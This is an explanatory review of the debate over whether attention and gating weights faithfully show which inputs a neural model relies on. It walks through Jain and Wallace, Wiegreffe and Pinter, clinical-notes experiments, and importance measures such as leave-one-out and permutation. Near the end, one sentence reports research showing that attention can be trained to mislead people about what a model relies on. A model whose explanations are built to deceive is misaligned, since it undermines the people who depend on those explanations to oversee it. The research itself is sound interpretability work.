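# Attention and Gating Weights as Evidence of Which Inputs a Model Relies On

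## What are attention and gating weights, and what would it mean for a model to rely on an input?

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes for one of its inputs, such as a word in a sentence. The network multiplies the input's representation by that number and then adds all the weighted representations together. Networks built this way translate text, classify medical notes and caption video. Anyone with access to the network can inspect the weights after a prediction, and many researchers have taken them as a measure of how much the network used each input. They would conclude that a word with a weight of 0.6 mattered far more than a word with a weight of 0.01. They have interpreted gating weights the same way. A gating weight can scale a whole stream of data, such as the soundtrack of a video. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether this interpretation is correct.

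The arithmetic is one weighted sum:

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each vᵢ is the value vector of input i, a list of numbers that represents that input, and each aᵢ is the input's attention weight. The attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so z is a weighted average of the value vectors. Later layers work from z. Training fixes the parameters of a function that computes new attention weights for each new sentence or image.

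### From scores to weights

That function first gives each input a score, which can be any real number. A second function, softmax, then turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The words of a three-word film review, "dull but charming", might have scores of 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If each value vector is a single number, −1 for "dull", 0 for "but" and 2 for "charming", the weighted sum is about 1.1. The logistic function, the usual way to map a number to the range from 0 to 1, converts this sum to a probability of 0.75 that the review is positive.

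Real scores come from learned formulas. Much of the later dispute concerns a fairly simple text classifier, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe step by step. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state hₜ for each word, a vector that represents the word in its context. Each hidden state receives the score

eₜ = u · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

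where u, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters and q is a query, for instance the representation of a question about the text. Softmax turns the scores into weights, the classifier averages the hidden states with those weights, and a last layer converts the average into a prediction. The hidden states therefore serve twice, once to produce the scores and once as the value vectors. When there is only one text and no question, as Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out, q is just another learned parameter, or the designer leaves the term out. This form has the name additive attention.

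The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses a different score. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had the network compute three vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word): a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. Without the division, they suspected, long vectors would give such large scores that softmax would all but stop responding to training. In matrix form the whole operation is

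Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The transformer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original model had eight heads per layer and six encoder layers, so each input token had 48 separate sets of weights over the sentence in the encoder alone. "The attention weight of a word" means little in such a model unless writers specify the layer, head and position, or how they averaged the weights.

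### Weights over whole sources

The same device works one level up, where the items to weigh are whole sources: an image, an audio track, a sensor, a document. The step at which a model combines them is fusion. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, built a model that predicts a film's genre from its poster and a summary of its plot. One layer turns the poster into a vector h_v and another turns the plot into a vector h_t. A gate g, computed from both sources together, then mixes them:

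h = g · h_v + (1 − g) · h_t

Every entry of g lies between 0 and 1. The two shares add up to one only because the two sources split a single gate. In the version for three or more sources, each source has its own gate, so the gates can all be high or all be low. The gate is also a vector with a separate entry for each unit of the layer, so giving a single figure for "the weight of the poster" requires choosing how to summarize those entries.

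Other designs put a softmax over the sources. *Attention-Based Multimodal Fusion for Video Description* (2017) applies attention to image, motion and audio features and recomputes the weights for each word of the caption. The model in *Multi-level Attention Fusion Network for Audio-visual Event Recognition* (2021) scales each source by its softmax weight, then concatenates the scaled vectors instead of adding them. Later layers can therefore treat each source differently, whatever weight it received.

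### Why the weights came to be read as importance

The formula makes this reading plausible. An input whose weight is zero adds nothing to z, and if the weights stay fixed, aᵢ is the rate at which z changes with vᵢ. The reading also works for the film review. Deleting "charming" and applying softmax to the two remaining scores lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.75 to 0.32. Deleting "dull" raises it to 0.85, and deleting "but" raises it only to 0.77. The weights rank the three words in the same order as the sizes of these changes. But this agreement depends on the example's numbers, and softmax does not guarantee it. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) nevertheless calls each weight a direct indication of how important its feature vector is relative to the others.

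Convenience is another reason people use these weights as explanations. The network computes them anyway, and there is one for each input, so they can be shown directly as a coloured heat-map over a sentence. Bastings and Filippova find this argument weak, because a gradient takes one line of code in a modern framework and at most one extra pass through the network.

Earlier neural machine translation models compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the network compute a new weighted sum over the English words for each French word it produced. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8. They also plotted the weights, and the plots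 looked like the word alignments a bilingual reader would draw. When "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European". For "l'homme", the weights for the article covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

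Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies. The gain in BLEU supports only the narrower claim that a network with attention translates better than one without it. They displayed alignments for four sentences, one chosen arbitrarily and three drawn at random from the test sentences of moderate length with no unknown words. They also noted that each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position, so a weight on the position of "Area" also applies to information about other words.

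The idea spread quickly anyway. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that self-attention might also make models more interpretable. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, cites several papers from 2015 to 2018 that used the weights to explain what a network had done.

In an early and fairly clean experiment on gating whole sources, Arevalo and colleagues generated artificial data in which a hidden coin flip decided which of two sources carried information about each example's class and which carried noise. They trained a single gated unit on the data without showing it the coin flips, and the gate's values correlated perfectly with them. A gate can therefore learn to track which source is informative. But the task strongly favoured this result, because each example had exactly one useful source and there was almost no network after the gate.

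Later papers on real data often assumed this reading or offered it as a guess. *Multi-level Attention Fusion Network for Audio-visual Event Recognition* assumes that a source's score is "proportional to the importance of the modality", where a modality is a type of data such as sound or image. *Bi-Bimodal Modality Fusion for Correlation-Controlled Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2021) presents the link between gating weights and the relative importance of text, sound and image only as a hypothesis.

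### Four claims behind one phrase

"The model relies on this input" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

It can mean that the output of the trained model changes when someone removes the input and leaves every parameter as it is. This is the removal effect, and it is what reliance means when the word stands alone. A common way to measure it over a whole dataset is permutation importance, which Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measures, define as

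E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here L is the error, Y is the true answer, f is the trained model, and X̃ⱼ is input j after shuffling, which gives each example another example's value. X₋ⱼ is all the other inputs, which stay in place. The result is the rise in average error. A known defect of shuffling is that when inputs depend on one another, it produces combinations that never occur in real data, and the model's behaviour on those can be misleading.

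A second claim is that the error rises when the model is trained again without the input. The usual name for this measure is leave-one-covariate-out, which *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) put forward:

E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Refitting differs from permutation importance because it trains a new model, f₋ⱼ, without input j. If another input carries overlapping information, the new model can use it to recover part of the missing signal. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses this to explain the scores that refitting gives to correlated inputs.

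Saying that a model relies on an input may also mean that the input predicts well by itself. Researchers can test this by training a model on that input alone and comparing it with a model that has no inputs and always gives the same answer. Burk and colleagues consider this comparison rarely useful for single variables but more useful for groups of variables. A source with its own encoder is such a group. A single-source variant is a version of a model that has only one source, and its error is that source's stand-alone error. Some researchers judge the weights against this error.

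In an early comparison of this kind, Arevalo and colleagues found that their gates favoured the plot summary for most genres but the poster for *Animation* and *Family*. They took this to be consistent with how well each source did alone. That was true for *Animation*, where the poster alone reached an F-score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.61 and the plot alone 0.43. For *Family*, the gates favoured the poster even though the plot did slightly better alone, at 0.50 against 0.46.

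Refitting without an input and training on it alone both tell us less about a particular network than the removal effect does. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), both measures, with squared error, converge to properties of the data if the fitted models approach the best possible predictions from the inputs they have. Two quite different networks could then receive the same scores.

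The fourth claim concerns people. Someone sees the highlighted word or the highlighted source and finds it a convincing reason for the prediction.

Two small cases are enough to distinguish the first three. In one, two thermometers give identical readings and a trained model happens to use only thermometer A. In the other, a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and a model has learned the rule.

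| Input | Removed from the trained model | Model refitted without it | Model given this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer A, which the model uses | Error rises | No change | Predicts well |
| Thermometer B, which the model ignores | No change | No change | Predicts well |
| Either of the two switches | Error rises | Error rises | No better than guessing |

A person who saw thermometer B highlighted would find that perfectly reasonable, and would be wrong about this model.

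### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for that last gap are faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both terms from earlier work and argued that researchers should stop conflating them. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge acts on reasoning the model did not use.

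Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

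By this standard, the translation plots were evidence of plausibility. They matched what a bilingual reader expects, but a network could in principle produce the same plots while the information reached the output by another route, so they leave open whether the weights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

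### Gradient importance, leave-one-out and rank correlation

To test faithfulness without asking people, researchers compare the weights with other measures of an input's effect on the output.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change in the input. Jain and Wallace compute it for each word while holding the attention weights fixed, so it captures the word's effect through its representation and not through any shift in the weights. The output can be sensitive to an input that contributed nothing to it. If the output is 5x and x is 0, the gradient is 5 but the contribution is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contribution here, and Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for measures of this kind. Gradients can also be close to zero in a well-fitted model, even for inputs that matter. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues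 (2026) observe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that feature attribution often measures local sensitivity and not necessarily the effect of an intervention that a person would care about.

Leave-one-out makes the larger change to the input. The experimenter deletes one word, runs the trained model again and records how much the output changes, then restores the word and deletes the next. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs. This measures the removal effect for a single prediction, without refitting the model, as the deletions in the film review above did. However, a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in output can come from the unusual input rather than the loss of that word. Jain and Wallace grant that neither measure is sufficient to interpret a network, but each has a known meaning, which they were unwilling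 to assume for attention weights.

The comparison is usually a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two orderings agree. Jain and Wallace use Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the film review, the weights and the leave-one-out effects agree on all three pairs, so tau is 1; if they disagreed on one pair, it would be 0.33. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two measures put 70% of the pairs in the same order. Spearman's rho, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks.

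Tau counts every pair of words equally, which matters for long texts. A film review of 179 words, the average length in one of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used, contains 15,931 pairs. If only a few words affect the prediction, nearly all of those pairs consist of two unimportant words, so tau can be low even when both measures rank the same few words highest.

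## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and are they the only weights that fit?

Jain and Wallace checked whether attention weights rank the words of a text in the same order as gradient importance and leave-one-out do, and they searched for other weights that would have led the network to the same prediction. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the rankings should agree and different weights should produce different predictions. For networks with a recurrent encoder, neither expectation held consistently. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the finding on rankings but arguing that the existence of other weights proves much less than it seems to.

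### How well the rankings agree

Jain and Wallace trained text models with a single attention layer on ten English datasets. For seven of them, the model chooses between two labels. These datasets contain sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may mention a bad drug reaction, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, business or world news, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for diabetes and one for acute or chronic anaemia. For two others, the model answers questions. One has CNN articles with a name to fill in, and the other, bAbI, has artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts from the story. For SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

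The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A simple encoder, included for comparison, passed each word through one layer on its own, so no word affected another's hidden state. It was about as accurate as the LSTM on the classification tasks but much worse at answering questions. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for each dataset. Where a cell has several figures, each is for a separate class.

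| Dataset | Average length in words | Weights and gradients, LSTM | Weights and gradients, simple encoder | Weights and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
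| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |

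With the LSTM, the weights and the gradients agree somewhat on most datasets and hardly at all on a few. For baseball posts, tau is 0.08, which means that they put 54% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Statistical significance is a poor measure of agreement here, because a long text has enough pairs to make even a weak correlation significant. Tau was about the same for the anaemia notes and the SST sentences, but the correlation was significant for all the notes and for fewer than 60% of the sentences.

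The simple encoder does much better, and some algebra explains why. For a choice between two labels, the classifier's output before the logistic function is, apart from a constant, a weighted average of one number per word:

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Here sₜ measures how strongly hidden state t favours the positive label. In the simple encoder, word t affects only its own sₜ. These gradient calculations also hold the attention weights fixed, so the gradient for word t is its attention weight aₜ times the rate at which sₜ changes with the word, up to a factor shared by all words. In an LSTM, the word also affects other words' hidden states, so its gradient is a sum of terms with many different attention weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the weak correlations.

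The many unimportant words in long texts probably don't fully explain the low tau. Jain and Wallace argued that noise from such words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But those two measures agreed with each other better than the weights agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in tau on average, with SNLI as the only exception. Tau between the weights and leave-one-out was also about 0.375 higher for the simple encoder than for the LSTM, on texts with just as many unimportant words. The weights and the other measures may still pick the same few top words, as Jain and Wallace conceded, and those are the words a person looking at a heat-map mostly cares about.

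### Other weights, same prediction

The search for alternative weights needs two measures of distance, one for predictions and one for weights. For predictions, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the size of the change in either class's probability. Deleting "charming" lowered the probability of a positive review from 0.75 to 0.32, so the TVD was 0.43.

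For the weights they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m), where m = (a + b) / 2 and KL(a ‖ m) = a₁ ln(a₁/m₁) + … + aₙ ln(aₙ/mₙ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no word has weight in both sets. In "dull but charming", swapping the weights of "dull" and "charming" gives a JSD of only about 0.10, although the probability of a positive review falls from 0.75 to 0.46.

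In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even when a single word had held most of the weight. For example, the LSTM gave a negative IMDB review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat-map suggested that "waste" was largely responsible. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

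In the second experiment, an optimiser searched for the weights that differed most from the learned ones for each text, as measured by JSD, while keeping the prediction within a TVD of 0.01 of the original for classification and 0.05 for questions. For many texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the "waste of time" review, the alternative weights highlighted "was", and the probability was still 0.01. It was slightly harder to find very different weights for texts with one dominant word, but the trend was weak.

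The main exception was the diabetes notes. When the LSTM predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the optimiser could not change the weights much without altering the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate the disease, so the network loses its evidence if it stops attending to them. For notes without diabetes, the optimiser could change the weights almost freely.

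The search's frequent success is not surprising, because the weighted average above is one number and the weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to one, and the average must stay the same. For "dull but charming", with values of −1, 0 and 2, weights of 0, 0.46 and 0.54 give the same probability as the original 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Three words leave one direction in which the weights can move without changing the output, and 179 words leave 177, as long as no weight becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point about yes-or-no predictions, and they observe that random shuffling had much more effect on the CNN questions, which have a wide range of possible answers. They also discount some of the examples, such as the question "Where is Sandra?", because both John and Sandra go to the garden in the story and the optimiser merely moved the weight from one mention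 of "garden" to the other.

### The follow-up on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated both tests on medical records, where a misleading explanation could do harm. Their networks used intensive-care notes to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 surgical patients at Mass General Hospital to predict complications after hip and knee operations. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 words.

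The correlations repeated the earlier pattern, with a mean tau between weights and gradients of 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple encoder. But alternative weights left the prediction unchanged in a large majority of cases for every encoder, including the simple one. A network's weights can therefore rank words much as the gradients do even when many other sets of weights would give the same answer, as we would expect from the counting argument.

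Jain and colleagues also tested attention weights derived from a logistic regression, which gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed, interpretable coefficient. For each note, they applied softmax to the magnitudes of its words' coefficients and used the results in place of the trained LSTM's own attention weights. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

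| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned weights | Same LSTM, regression weights swapped in | LSTM trained with regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

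The regression weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet on most tasks they did nearly as well. The 25 conditions are a partial exception, since the swap lowered AUC by 0.05 there. In one respect this is better evidence than the optimiser's results, because a single rule produced the weights for all the notes, rather than weights tailored to each prediction. Attention also clearly helped on these tasks, so the result cannot be dismissed by saying that the network had no use for attention.

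### What the existence of other weights proves

The argument that Jain and Wallace draw from the alternative weights has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation of a prediction identifies the inputs that were responsible for it.
2. For many texts, very different attention weights give almost the same prediction when the rest of the network stays as it is.
3. Those weights identify different inputs, such as "was" instead of "waste", and both cannot be responsible.

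The conclusion is that the learned weights do not tell us why the network made its prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the third premise. They write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the existence of one explanation does not make another false. The two thermometers with identical readings support this. If a network always puts all its weight on thermometer A, moving the weight to thermometer B would give the same output every time, yet the network does use A. Replacing A's reading with one from another day changes the output, but replacing B's does not. The learned weights describe this network correctly even though other weights fit equally well, so an explanation can be faithful without being unique.

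In this example, we know the weights are right about the thermometers only because we changed the readings and watched the output. In a later joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled Jain's answer to the objection in a blog post at the time. Jain had agreed that several valid causes can exist, but asked whether attention tells us which one the model used. The alternative weights cannot show whether it does.

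Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection concerns the second premise. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce the alternatives. They had acknowledged this, noting that the attention layer might assign the alternative weights a very low probability.

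How much this objection matters depends on the claim. Hand-made weights are no evidence that a network could have learned to attend to entirely different words. But overwriting a trained network's weights directly tests how much its output depends on where the weight falls, much as deleting a word tests how much the output depends on that word. The permutation results support the more modest claim that the trained network's output hardly depends on where the weight falls, and the objection does not apply to that claim.

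### The four tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four experiments to show when attention weights should count as an explanation. They used the same LSTM design and six of the two-label datasets, leaving out the tweets because some were no longer online. The scores in the table are F-scores, and the last two columns are for an "adversary", a whole network that they trained to have different weights.

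| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's mean JSD from the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

They first trained the network with every word's weight fixed at the same value. On three of the six datasets, this lowered the score by less than 0.01. They concluded that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from later tests. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its score fell by 0.009, barely more than the 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups.

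This test weakens one part of the original argument, because 20 Newsgroups had by far the lowest correlations among the two-label datasets. But on the four remaining datasets, the mean tau between weights and gradients was still only 0.37 to 0.47.

A large JSD between learned and alternative weights is less remarkable if two ordinary training runs already produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The weights changed little between runs on SST, but they varied a lot on the notes of patients without diabetes, which made it less striking that the optimiser had moved those weights easily.

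Variation between runs gives a fair baseline for the search, but it also shows that the same data and design can produce different heat-maps. Jain and Wiegreffe later offered this as a second reading of the results, one that does not support attention as a faithful explanation. The variation does not necessarily mean that any single network's weights are unfaithful, because two networks that start from different parameters may learn to rely on different words. However, we cannot tell from the weights alone whether that has happened.

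**Weights as a guide for a simpler model.** In their third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the LSTM's attention weights outside the LSTM. They trained a model that processes each word separately, with no information about its neighbours, and made it average the words using weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's weights are arbitrary, they should not help this model.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
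|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, which helped more than equal weights. The differences are small on SST and very large on diabetes. This is good evidence that the LSTM's attention layer finds informative words.

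It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM relies on. The scores show that certain words are useful to another model, and a network can put weight on useful words while most of its information reaches the output by another route. The LSTM also computed these weights from the full text while learning to predict the label, so the weights could give the other model some information about context, which it is supposed to lack.

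**An adversary trained as a whole.** To answer their own complaint about hand-made weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the predictions of an ordinary network while attending to other words. For each text, the training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where ŷ stands for a prediction, α for the attention weights, *a* for the adversary and *b* for the ordinary network. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart at the expense of matching predictions. One set of parameters now had to work for every text, which is a much harder requirement than finding separate weights for each one.

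Such networks exist. All the adversaries in the first of the two tables were about as accurate as the ordinary network, though their weights differed from its weights by more than half the maximum JSD. Stronger settings produced greater divergence on some datasets. On IMDB, one adversary reached a mean JSD of 0.615 with an F-score of 0.905, and its predicted probabilities differed from the ordinary network's by only 0.022 on average. On SST, divergence barely reduced performance at any setting. The diabetes data were again an exception, since raising the mean JSD to 0.646 lowered the F-score from 0.775 to 0.690, below what equal weights achieved.

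Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of these results support the view that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though they found that searching separately for each text had made it look considerably easier than it is. They put more emphasis on the last row of the guide table, which uses adversaries with λ set to 0.001. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights were worse guides than equal weights. They took this to mean that the adversary had lost something the ordinary network had learned about the data. Anaemia was the exception. They argued that its large share of positive cases and the handful of telltale words in its notes kept the adversary's weights closer to the ordinary ones.

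Another reading of that row seems at least as natural. The training objective rewards an adversary for putting weight where the ordinary network puts little, so its weights should be a poor guide to which words are informative. The IMDB adversary still classified reviews as well as the ordinary network did, which was possible only if the hidden states of other words contained the relevant information. In such a network, a low weight on an informative word is weak evidence about whether the network uses that word. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) later showed that developers can train attention weights to mislead people about what a model relies on.

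Jain and Wallace showed that a heat-map from an LSTM classifier is not alone evidence that the highlighted words produced the prediction, and the trained adversaries strengthened that case. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are far from random, that the result varies with the dataset, and that the existence of other weights that fit does not by itself make an explanation false.

### Is gradient importance a fair yardstick?

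Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the weak correlations between attention weights and gradient importance, and called that evidence convincing. But a weak correlation shows only that the two measures differ, and gradient importance might be the inaccurate one.

The objection that gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution applies less here than it might seem. Jain and Wallace differentiated the output with respect to the entry that records which vocabulary word is in a given position. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient with respect to that vector, which is what Bastings and Filippova call saliency, though Jain and Wallace discard its sign. It is still a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, so it can miss the effect of removing a word entirely, which leave-one-out measures directly.

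Later work questioned whether methods should be checked against each other at all. Neely and colleagues (2021, discussed in the review by Bibal and colleagues) compared attention with five attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the credit for a prediction. They found only slight agreement among all six and concluded that agreement should not be used to judge them. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the test assumes the other method is nearly ideal.

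That objection is sound, but it does not invalidate the original result. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures, which agreed with each other better than with attention. They also admitted that no one can say objectively how high the correlation ought to be. Their result does rule out using attention weights as a quick substitute for gradients or leave-one-out in these LSTMs.

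Bastings and Filippova argued, more practically, that attribution methods are better than attention for finding the inputs that matter most to a prediction. That was the goal in most of the papers they looked at, where the implied user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Attribution methods usually follow the computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point along the way, where each representation may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers kept grading attention by its agreement with gradients, since gradients good enough to be the standard could be used directly. Even for translation, where the heat-maps had looked convincing, they cite a 2019 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods recovered word alignments better than attention did.

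They acknowledged that attribution methods have problems. Some have given unreliable or unintuitive results, and a single score per word cannot express how words work together. They also thought it reasonable to study what attention does inside a network. Bibal and colleagues answer that networks learn attention weights anyway to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add that the dispute has prompted researchers to design more faithful forms of attention. These are reasons to keep working on attention, but not to prefer today's weights over an attribution method when both are available.

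### How later reviews and recent work describe the dispute

The reviews mostly treat the question as unsettled. Brauwers and Frasincar, who elsewhere call a weight a direct indication of importance, advise extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. They consider the weights useful for diagnosis when someone already knows which parts of the data a model should focus on. Bibal and colleagues say the real disagreement is about the alternative weights, not the correlations. They also point out that later contributors used different tasks and networks, which makes their results hard to compare.

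Task differences might explain some of the conflict. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention was little more than a gate in tasks with a single text, such as sentiment classification. In translation and other tasks with two texts, changing the weights badly hurt performance, and attention looked more like an explanation. But the original correlations do not follow this division neatly. They were about as high for SNLI, which has two texts, as for film reviews, and were among the lowest for the CNN and bAbI questions.

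By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe, the original opponents, agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model, and that both search procedures had found alternative weights. They also thought that attention was no longer very useful for explaining single predictions, and presented this as part of a change in the tasks that researchers care about, with the question-answering benchmarks StrategyQA and MMLU as examples. They listed the number of weights in transformers as a separate difficulty. For an input of 100 tokens, a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of weights, whereas the LSTM classifiers produced one. They still considered attention important for understanding the general mechanisms of transformers.

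Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the two 2019 studies but disagree on how the argument ended. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, refers to a consensus that attention maps give at least "an" explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the same defence for a model that reads legal cases, then checks its claim by removing the highest-weighted sentences. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a continuing debate and looks for ways to combine the weights with established attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises the opposing point that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention.

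Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, present the dispute as resolved in favor of treating attention as a partial signal that researchers must check by intervening in the model. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the argument that causal intervention is necessary. That overstates the 2019 paper, which concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful one. But research has shifted toward intervention, as they describe, and the newer experiments change the weights inside language models and observe the effect on the output.

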